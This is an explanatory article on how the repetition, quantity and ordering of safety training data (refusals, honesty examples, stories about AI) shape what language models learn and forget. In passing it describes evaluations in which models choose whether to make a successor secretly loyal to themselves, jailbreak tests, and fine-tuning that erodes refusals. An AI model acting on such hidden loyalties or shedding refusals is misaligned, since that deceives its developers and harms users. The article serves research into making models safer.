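# How the repetition and ordering of safety-relevant training data affect what language models learn

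## Amount, repetition and position in a training run

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers train a model on trillions of them. A small part of that text bears on safety, such as conversations in which an assistant refuses to help with a crime or admits that it doesn't know something, and stories and articles about how AI systems behave. Developers choose how much of this text to include, how often to repeat it and when to show it during training. Experiments often change more than one of these at once, so it helps to distinguish them before reading the results.

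### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, each starting from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) left by the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole sequence for an open model with about 375 billion weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicted the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It got most of its knowledge and general command of language from this stage.

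Midtraining kept the same task but, over about 1.9 trillion tokens, shifted the mix of text towards long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. During this stage, the team also lowered the learning rate, the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its peak. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant. The team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five versions and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example conversations that show the desired responses.

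Supervised fine-tuning more commonly comes first in post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training the Allen Institute for AI's open models with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives their sizes for the smaller Olmo 3 model and for SmolLM3, another small open model.

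| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion tokens | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |

A million tokens of refusals would make up about 130 times as large a share of Olmo 3's post-training data as of its pretraining data.

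Midtraining is loosely defined. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that still includes some general text, and they find published examples ranging from 2% to 20% of training. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes phases in which the learning rate falls from phases that increase the length of text a model can handle.

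### What one weight update does

During pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, a training step works like this. The model takes in a batch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. With p at 0.25 the loss is 1.39; with p at 0.9 it is 0.11. The training program then computes the gradient, which records how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

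new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response tokens. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a known next token, but each update is also a small change to the weights.

Training on a document shifts weights that the model also uses for other text, so later updates on other text can shift them back. The size of the shift depends on the state of the model at the time. A document that the model already predicts well has a low loss and usually moves the weights little. The same refusal can therefore have a different effect the first time the model trains on it than the fifth, or early in training than late.

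### Refusals, honesty and descriptions of AI

Refusal data pairs a harmful request with a response that declines it. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat unnoticed, and the assistant declines, gives the reason in a sentence and suggests ringing the neighbour instead. Such pairs are normally used in post-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made them from the most harmful pages in a web corpus and added them to pretraining as well.

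Honesty data teaches a model to answer when it can and otherwise to admit that it can't. The K2 Team generated short factual questions from public sources and had a language model check whether each answer depended on a missing date, version or source. A question about the calories in some product got a target label meaning "I don't know", while a question about a clearly dated historical event kept its answer. The team then sampled four responses to each question and kept only the fully correct answers and the abstentions.

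Descriptions of AI are texts about AI systems, such as a news story in which a company asks its AI to design a successor, and the AI builds one to the company's specification even though its own preferences will not carry over. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) generated almost 15 million synthetic documents of this kind, which a language model wrote to look like ordinary articles, papers, textbook chapters or stories. The AI behaves well in about half of them and badly in the other half. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a variant in the assistant's own voice. It inserted a first-person comment, 53 tokens long on average, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, the assistant judges the preceding text against a written list of values.

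### Four quantities

"More safety data" can refer to any of four things: the number of distinct texts, the number of passes (how often the model sees each text), the share of the training mix they make up, or their position, meaning the stretch of training in which the model sees them. A full pass over a dataset is called an epoch. Multiplying the number of texts by the number of passes gives the total number of showings. The dose can be measured as this total or as the share.

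Upweighting means raising the share of one kind of data, either by adding new examples or by repeating old ones. An upweighting figure alone doesn't show which method the developer used. Ettinger and colleagues used repeats. In one of their illustrations, they discard the worst 40% of a pool of web text and include the best 5% seven times.

How well a model memorises a passage depends on the passage's share of the training data as well as the number of times it appears. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted the same test passages, some once and others up to 256 times, into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and, with the same counts, into another of 500 billion. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and the models trained on the smaller corpus memorised it better.

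An example shows how to tell the four apart. Suppose a training run has 400,000 slots for documents of equal length, and the developer fills 4,000 of them with stories about well-behaved AI systems.

| Condition | Distinct stories | Passes | Showings | Share of whole run | Share of last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Varied | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 1% | 1% |
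| Repeated, late | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1% | 10% |

The "repeated" and "varied" models receive the same dose, spread over the run in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of repeating stories instead of adding new ones. If the two models behave alike, the developer can save the cost of the 3,000 additional stories. The comparison does not show whether four passes over the same 1,000 stories work better than one. Testing that would require another model that sees each of those stories once, and therefore receives a quarter of the dose.

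Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared repeating a small set of worked reasoning examples with training once on a larger set. They fixed the total number of weight updates at 51,200, with one example per update. Olmo 3 7B averaged 39% on three mathematics and science tests after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, and 17% after a single pass over 51,200. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the reverse on other tasks, where fresh examples gave a lower loss on held-out text than repeats did for the same budget of passes. The results may conflict partly because they use different measures, since held-out loss also kept rising in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs while test scores improved. Both results concern skill at a task, so they don't establish how repetition affects refusals.

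Comparing "repeated" with "repeated, late" nearly isolates the effect of position, because the stories, the number of passes and the total are the same. But putting the 4,000 showings in the last 40,000 slots also raises their local share from 1% to 10% and brings the four showings of each story closer together. A difference between "varied" and "repeated, late" could come from either variety or position, because both change.

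### Why timing and dose get confused

The late condition above takes some care to arrange, because introducing the stories later without changing their share of the mix also reduces how many the model sees. At a constant 1% share, a model that gets the stories from the beginning of training sees 4,000. Starting 20% of the way through leaves 3,200, starting at 60% leaves 1,600, and starting at 90% leaves 400. If the last of these models behaves worst, the reason could be the late start or the fact that it saw only a tenth as many stories as the first.

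Sam and colleagues introduced safety data at several points in pretraining, and they acknowledge that the models that started later were trained on less of it. They reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. This rules out the idea that more safety data always makes a model safer, but some intermediate amount could still be best regardless of when the data is introduced.

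Moving a fixed amount of data to a different point in training can also change how concentrated it is. Tice and colleagues spread roughly 500 million tokens of AI stories throughout a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, where they made up about 1% of the text, or put the same stories in a final extra stage of one billion tokens, where they made up half. Their model with stories from the start of pretraining is even harder to compare, because it trained on about eleven times as many story tokens. Minder and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of position. Their early and late models trained on the same comments, once each, though the comments were still more concentrated in the late model's training. Another model trained on every comment both early and late, so it differs from the early model in both repetition and position.

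Another approach is to vary start time and share together and compare all the combinations. Liu and colleagues did this with computer code, in models of 70 and 160 million weights. An 80% share of code gave the best results when it began early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it began 105 billion tokens into a run of 128 billion. A bigger share also did not make up for a later start, as results worsened from a 10% share beginning at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion. If each mix ran to the end, the two later models trained on about 13 billion tokens of code each and the earliest on only 8.6 billion, so a shortage of code cannot explain the decline. Starting later also meant training on code at a lower learning rate, which is part of the effect of position here. These results are good evidence that position has an effect of its own for code in very small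 models. Only experiments on refusals can show whether refusals behave the same way.

### What the experiments measure

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour occurs, most often compliance with a harmful request. Another language model usually judges the responses. Sam and colleagues average over five sampled responses to each prompt, whereas Minder and colleagues, on most of their tests, count an attack as successful if any of five responses complies. A model with an independent 10% chance of complying each time would score 10% under averaging and 41% under the any-of-five rule (1 − 0.9⁵). Because counting rules differ, rates from different papers are rarely comparable, and comparisons within one paper are much safer.

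Misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model takes the option that the researchers define as misaligned. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 two-choice questions to measure this. One tells the model to design its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. They put each question in eight formats, covering both orders of the answers, because small models often favour whichever option comes first. Choosing at random gives a rate of 50%, so a rate in the forties doesn't necessarily mean that a model consistently tends to misbehave. The questions also test only which action a model picks from a list, which may differ from what it would do with real tools and a long task.

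Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, should be reported alongside the attack success rate because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score against attacks. The K2 Team's comparison of its new flagship with its predecessor, K2-V2, shows the tradeoff. On a scale where 1 is best, the new model scored lower than K2-V2 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals (0.918 vs. 0.967), but higher on harmless requests that merely look risky (0.800 vs. 0.637). Both models had the same overall safety average, 0.901.

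### Four tests of robustness

Safe behaviour is robust if it survives conditions other than those of its training. Experiments on safety data check this in four ways.

*Adversarial prompts* are requests worded to defeat the model's refusals, for instance as a role-play. Some test sets use fixed prompts, while others adapt to the model under attack, either by having a second model rewrite the request after each failure or by using a program to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The K2 Team notes that its own scores are probably optimistic because they come from fixed prompts.

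*Benign fine-tuning* is later training on harmless data unrelated to safety. Sam and colleagues use one epoch of school mathematics problems. Minder and colleagues use 60,000 chemistry examples, after which their models' compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The test is relevant to ordinary customers who adapt a model to their own work, because nobody was attacking these models.

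An effect from pretraining or midtraining may not last through *further post-training*, when the developer turns the model into an assistant. This later training often includes safety data of its own, which can erase an earlier effect or hide it by making every model behave well, whether or not it saw the early data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence so far as mixed, with some effects persisting through reinforcement learning and others tending to disappear when developers train the model to reason.

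Testing a model on *situations unlike the training data* shows whether it has learned more than the cases it saw. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of their questions but none for the other 1,503, which they drew from textbooks. Minder and colleagues used moral dilemmas from a benchmark that their training did not target. On those dilemmas, the model that saw comments only late in training did no better than a model that saw none, although it resisted jailbreaks at least as well as one that saw them from the start.

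## What repeated exposure does: memorisation and diminishing returns

A passage usually changes a model's weights less the second time the model trains on it, because the loss on that passage starts lower. Early updates mostly strengthen patterns that the passage shares with other text, while later ones increasingly store its exact wording. The value of repeating data therefore depends on how far learning has shifted towards memorisation, and on whether the model needs to learn something new or only to use something it has already learned.

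### From the pattern to the wording

The update usually shrinks because the gradient of the loss gets smaller as the model assigns the correct token a higher probability. The model computes its next-token probabilities from a score for each candidate token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that token. This gradient is −0.75 at p = 0.25 and −0.1 at p = 0.9. The gradients for all the weights are computed from these output errors, so they usually shrink as well.

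When a model first trains on a refusal that begins "I can't help you get into someone else's flat", much of its error is in features shared by many refusals, such as opening by declining. Training corrects this quickly because other examples push the weights in the same direction. The remaining error is in details that no general rule predicts, such as the choice of "someone else's flat" over "your neighbour's home", so the model has to memorise the wording to lower the loss further. There is no sharp line between learning the shared features and memorising the wording, and a single update can do some of both.

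Kopiczko and colleagues tracked memorisation during supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions by measuring how often the model's top guess for the next token matched the training text. For Olmo 3 7B, the match rate was 76% after one pass over 51,200 examples, 92% after eight passes over 6,400, and 100% after 32 passes over 1,600. No model could guess every token of an unfamiliar solution thousands of tokens long, so after 32 passes this one had memorised the text.

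### What another pass is worth

The best-known formula for the value of repeated pretraining data comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would give the same loss. The constant R\* equals (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the fraction of value lost with each repeat. Fitting R\* to 182 training runs gave 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous pass.

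For four epochs, R is 3 and D′ = U + 15.39U × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 3.73U. Four passes are therefore worth almost as much as four times the data. For 40 epochs, R is 39 and D′ is only 15.17U.

| Epochs | Worth, in multiples of the dataset | Value of the last pass compared with fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.58 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.17 | 8% |

However long training continues, the total never exceeds 16.39U.

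The formula is well supported for small numbers of epochs. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. Both models processed about the same number of tokens, so the comparison separates the effect of repetition from that of the amount of training. The figure for 40 epochs is much less reliable. The formula does not allow for a model getting worse with more epochs, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that it badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs.

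In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition directly by comparing training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh data. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight. Under the 2023 formula, this takes about 25 epochs. Part of the gap may arise because Chai and Xiong used small models and left out weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero and makes repetition less harmful. Both studies support a few passes over a pretraining corpus, but their estimates differ on how quickly the benefit then runs out.

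Chai and Xiong's newer work also explains why the best number of passes varies with model size. They found that using repeats in place of fresh text raises the loss by about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = R × N/U and N is the number of weights. For the same repeats of the same text, this increase is about twelve times as large in a model ten times larger. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four. A developer who chooses the number of passes by testing a small model may therefore repeat the same dataset too often when training a large one.

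### A small subset repeated many times

Those results come from repeating a whole corpus. Safety data is normally a small part of the training data, and a developer who wants more of it would repeat only that part.

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported an early experiment on partial repetition. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% appeared once and the other 10% were repeats of a small subset. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny subset thousands of times, harmed performance much less.

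Hernandez and colleagues suspect the damage peaks when the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses much of the model's capacity. Results from a copying test fit this explanation. The models had to predict a paragraph that had already appeared several times in the prompt, which requires no prior knowledge of the text. When repeated data made up 3% of training, at the most damaging repeat count, the models copied as badly as models a third of their size, although their overall loss matched that of models only about 15% smaller. After fine-tuning, the damaged models forgot the repeated subset but still performed worse than models that had never trained on it.

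Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found the same peak with a more modern training budget, scaled to the size of each model. They again gave repeats 10% of the tokens, so the experiment isolates the effect of how concentrated the repeats are. A model with 344 million weights did worst when it saw a pool of 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. A pool of that size would hold roughly 9,000 refusals of 500 tokens each. The model then performed only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. That percentage is less certain than the existence of the peak, because it depends on a curve fitted to six runs. The underlying rise in loss was modest, between 1% and 4% across the models they tested.

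A developer can reduce the harm from repetition by spreading the repeats over more texts. Chai and Xiong compared two mixes with the same number of distinct tokens and the same total number of repeats. In the first, half the training text came from passages seen twice, and in the second, a third came from passages seen four times. The second mix gave a slightly higher loss, by 0.004 bits per byte.

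### Verbatim recall

Memorisation is easiest to see when a model recites its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages recited rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so each doubling added a similar number of percentage points. The models rarely recited passages that occurred only a few times. One model with 2.7 billion weights recited 54% of passages that occurred 100 times.

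To rule out lucky guesses, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. However, passages that appear often on the web also differ from rare ones in other ways. In another family of models, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to recall than those with 159 to 196, apparently because many passages in the first group were mostly blank space. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting passages themselves, and recall also rose with repetition.

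A model may store text that it doesn't recite on a given test. Lengthening the prompt from 50 tokens to 450 raised recall from 33% to 65% in Carlini and colleagues' largest model. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports that checking only the model's single most likely output underestimates what repeated sampling can extract, and that the gap is larger for text with more copies in the training data.

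### Forgetting between exposures

A model's gains from one exposure to a text start to fade as it trains on other text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this by adding invented passages, including one about political reform on Mars under a leader called Zorgon, to the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. The probability the model assigned to the correct ending of a test sentence jumped after each exposure, then declined until the next one. The model learned a fact when these gains accumulated faster than they faded.

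The fading slowed over time. Each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled, the model lost about the same share of its original gain. Chang and colleagues infer that if the interval between exposures to a fact is longer than some threshold, each gain disappears before the next exposure and the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. The threshold was much shorter when they cut the number of text sequences in each update from 2,048 to 128, because the model then forgot faster.

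Models can also learn less from repeated text when the repeats come too close together. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same text the same number of times, either in complete passes or by repeating each section several times in a row before moving on. Consecutive repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with complete passes, whereas shuffling the sections within each pass changed it by less than 0.01. The models trained on consecutive repeats predicted their training text hardly any better than new text, which suggests that they had memorised it briefly and then forgotten much of it.

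### Paraphrase and exact repetition

Chang and colleagues also compared exact repetition with paraphrasing. The model saw either the same passage ten times or ten paraphrases of it at the same points in training, so only the wording differed. Exact repeats gave a larger immediate gain, even on test sentences worded differently from the passage. But the model usually forgot faster after exact repeats, and about 2,000 steps into the experiment the two conditions had reached similar levels.

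The advantage of paraphrases over exact repeats in slowing forgetting was clearest in the earliest version of the model tested, which had trained on 170 billion tokens. The version that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens forgot reworded facts at the same rate after paraphrases as after exact repeats, and it forgot conclusions that combined several sentences faster after paraphrases.

Paraphrases may matter more for whether the model can use a fact at all. According to Chang and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed in 2023 that a model needs to see knowledge in varied forms during pretraining to retrieve it reliably. The Mars passage shows a likely reason. If the model always reads that the planet "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership", it can lower its loss by learning that "Zorgon" follows "political reform under". A question about which leader changed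 the government of Mars doesn't contain those words, so that link may not help. When the wording varies, the model can lower its loss every time by linking Zorgon to the reform itself.

### Many passes over a few reasoning examples

Repetition can work much better in supervised fine-tuning on reasoning than the pretraining results suggest. Kopiczko and colleagues found this in all three models they compared. The table gives average scores on their mathematics and science tests for the same number of updates. The Qwen3 models are open models from Alibaba.

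| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 39% | 38% | 26% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| 128 | 400 | 38% | 30% | 12% |

All three models did far better after eight epochs than after one. Further repetition affected them to different degrees, and the smallest lost most of its gain by 128 epochs. The researchers had chosen each model's learning rate for the single-epoch run, so the setup did not favour repetition.

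Much of the improvement came from models finishing their answers more often. After a single epoch, they often reasoned until they ran out of space. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3 7B finished 31% of its attempts after one epoch and 99% after 16, and the share of all attempts it got right rose from 13% to 40%. Among finished attempts, accuracy hardly changed, at 43% after one epoch and 41% after 16. This comparison may hide some improvement in reasoning, because the single-epoch model could have finished mainly the easier questions. Even so, the higher score is weak evidence that repetition taught the model any science.

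A second experiment is consistent with this. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B for 16 epochs on 400 solutions whose final answers were all wrong. It scored 29% on GPQA, compared with 23% when trained on correct solutions. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so contained more useful reasoning. Alternatively, the model may have mainly learned how to lay out and conclude a long solution, which it could learn from either set.

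Kopiczko and colleagues checked for forgetting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They compared repeated passes over 200 examples with single passes over larger sets, using the same number of updates. Both lowered the score, but repetition lowered it less. They scored the test from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so unfinished answers could not affect the result. The test covers general knowledge, so it does not show whether the model kept its refusals or its willingness to admit ignorance.

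### Using memorisation to decide when to stop

If gains run out once a model has memorised its training examples, developers can use memorisation to decide when to stop repeating them. Kopiczko and colleagues propose tracking how often the model's top prediction matches the training text and stopping when this approaches 100%. The check takes little compute, but it can stop training too late. Qwen3-4B scored best after eight epochs, when its predictions matched 96% of the text, and scored worse after 16 epochs, when they matched 99.9%.

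Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (*Train Smarter, Not Longer*, 2026) used forgetting to decide when to show text again. They trained a model of 100 million weights on web text without repeats, then compared its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. The loss was lower on the earlier text, but this gap mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion further tokens. They argue that developers should wait about this long before repeating a text, because until then the model still retains most of what a repeat would teach it.

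They tested the idea by mixing 800 million tokens of mathematics with different amounts of web text to vary the interval between repeats. Scores on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs with an interval of 850 million tokens, about 125 epochs with 950 million, and about 175 with 1.6 billion. Doubling the interval to 3.2 billion made little further difference.

These numbers are far above the usual four epochs, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. A longer interval also meant more web text in the mix, and web text helped by itself. Adding 50 million tokens of it to the mathematics-only data greatly improved results while barely changing the interval. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this confound and leave to future work a scheduler that would adjust repetition automatically during training.

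A theoretical approach gives a much stricter limit on repetition. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) used a model's training loss and the amount of information it had absorbed to calculate a ceiling on its expected loss on new text. For a model trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, the ceiling was lowest after about one epoch. Stopping there is probably too cautious, because the ceiling can rise while the real loss is still falling. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the measured loss usually improved for several epochs.

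### An existing ability or stored text

Repetition can help a model even when the model memorises its training data. Olmo 3 7B memorised all 1,600 worked solutions it was trained on and also did better on questions it had never seen. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining, but they haven't established the mechanism.

Their results fit that view. The model had already learned a good deal of mathematics and science before fine-tuning. Every example, whatever its subject, also demonstrated the same habit of working through a problem and then ending with an answer, so even a small set contained many different instances of the habit. By contrast, the model has no earlier knowledge of an invented fact about Mars for fine-tuning to bring out. If it sees that fact in only one wording, repetition may teach it little more than that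 sentence.

These studies measured loss, verbatim recall, knowledge of facts, and scores on mathematics and science tests, not safety behaviour, so applying their results to refusals takes some guesswork. A pretrained model can already write a refusal, so a few repeated examples might be enough to bring out that ability. But the model also has to recognise which requests to refuse, and that may depend on how many different requests it has seen. Refusals are often formulaic, and Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text, such as computer code, did more harm when repeated many times, so refusals may become harmful after fewer repeats than ordinary prose.

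Suppose a developer repeats 200 refusals until the model has memorised them. The model might have learned to refuse harmful requests in general, to refuse only requests worded like those 200, or to refuse almost everything. Its loss on the training examples would be close to zero in each case. The developer could distinguish these outcomes only by testing the model on new requests, both harmful and harmless. Direct evidence must come from experiments that vary the number of refusals or harmful examples and measure the model's resulting behaviour.

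## How the order of data changes what is retained

Two training runs that use the same examples, each the same number of times, can produce different models if the order differs. Explaining why takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but predicting which order works best is much harder because several effects work against each other.

### Why order matters

Applying the weight-update rule T times gives:

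final weights = starting weights − (η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + η_T g_T)

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t and g_t is the gradient for the batch shown at that step. Order matters because g_t depends on the weights that the previous updates produced, so moving a batch changes its gradient and every gradient after it. If the learning rate were constant and each batch had a fixed gradient, the updates would add up to the same total in any order.

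Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. A refusal has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and has the gradient w − 1. A piece of ordinary text has the loss ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1 and has the gradient w + 1.

| Order | Weight after step 1 | Gradient at step 2 | Final weight | Final loss on the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then text | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
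| Text, then refusal | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The loss on the refusal was 0.5 before training, and the model trained on the refusal first ended with a higher loss.

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) gives a general expression for the gap between the final weights after two steps on datasets A and B in either order. The gap is approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H, the Hessian, measures how fast a gradient changes as the weights move. In the example both Hessians are 1, so the gap is 0.25 × (−1 − 1) = −0.5, as in the table. Cutting the learning rate to 0.1 shrinks its size to 0.02. Order can still matter at low learning rates because the effect builds up over many steps. At a rate of 0.1, taking five steps on the refusal and then five on the text produces a gap of 0.34.

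Sweeney used the expression to predict which order of two datasets would give a language model the lower loss on a third. With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right about 98% of the time for supervised fine-tuning and 99% for preference training. With 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73% and 72%. In a separate set of trials with 50 steps, it was 65%. Real training stages last thousands of steps, so finding out the effect of a given order usually requires an experiment.

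### Later updates overwrite earlier ones

Networks can lose an old ability while training on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since McCloskey and Cohen's work in 1989. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, reproduced it in small networks that learned to tell apart one pair of handwritten digits and then another. In one run, the network learned the new pair within tens of updates, while its accuracy on the old pair fell from 99% to about 16%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The network used the same two outputs for both pairs, and after training on the new digits, those outputs gave mostly wrong answers for the old ones.

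Accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points when each pair had its own two outputs, compared with 35 points when the pairs shared outputs. Forgetting was therefore far worse when old and new training required different responses from the same outputs. Refusing and complying conflict in this way because both determine the first words of a reply. Later training on compliance may thus weaken refusals much more than later training on unrelated material such as chemistry texts.

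How soon later training harms performance on an old task depends on how well the network had learned that task. If later training moves the weights by a small amount δ, the loss on the old task changes by about g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient of that loss and H is its Hessian. For a well-learned task, g is close to zero, so the change comes mainly from the second term, which quadruples when the movement doubles. The first few updates therefore do little harm. Kwapong also tested a network that had reached only 78% accuracy on its old tasks. Its old-task gradient was still almost as large as its new-task gradient, and the first term made up 57% of the estimated change, compared with 25% to 35% in the well-trained networks. If language models behave similarly, a model that has only weakly learned to refuse harmful requests could start to lose that behavior almost immediately.

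Forgetting also happens when the kind of text never changes, as Zuo and colleagues found for web text. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, saw the same when they tested finished language models on their own training batches: the models did about as well on early batches as on unseen text. Part of the reason is weight decay, the pull of all weights towards zero. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, update i enters the final weights multiplied by:

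c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay. At a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 0.1, each step removes 0.01% of what earlier updates contributed, so an update made 10,000 steps before the end keeps 37% of its original size. Early text loses even more influence than this, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to the rest of the network changing around the old update until it no longer helps.

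### A falling learning rate weakens late data

If later updates overwrite earlier ones, it makes sense to put the most valuable text last. Studies of deliberate ordering have had mixed results. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed moving from simple examples to more complex ones, and reported significantly better performance on new data. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image models and found almost no benefit under normal conditions from showing easy or hard examples first. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

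In work on language models, a curriculum now usually means sorting text by quality, with the best at the end. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ordering conflicts with the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training. Each gradient contributes to the final weights in proportion to the learning rate at that step. In the paper's standard setup, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a gradient at the end contributed 1/300 as much as the same gradient at the peak rate.

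Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the same 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality, so only the order differed. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text than the random order. This advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value. The table gives average scores on eight standard tests.

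| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Constant, then falls at the end | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Constant, final checkpoints averaged | 49.9 | 51.0 |

These small differences are weaker evidence than the loss curves. When the learning rate fell throughout training, the sorted order even scored slightly higher. Still, sorting helped most when the learning rate stayed high.

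Developers lower the learning rate for a good reason, however. At a high rate, the weights keep bouncing around a good solution, and the loss drops quickly once the rate starts to fall, as *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) illustrates. Averaging the weights from several late checkpoints removes some of this noise without shrinking the updates. Luo and colleagues got their best results by combining this averaging with a milder decay, to about a third of the peak rate. This improved average scores by 1.64% over random data order with standard decay.

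To test position more directly, Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models with 610 million weights, each on 50 billion tokens, and placed the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. In one version, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the drop, although the loss on new text kept falling after it. When the learning rate declines steadily to zero, the batches that the finished model fits best also come slightly before the end of training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports the same pattern.

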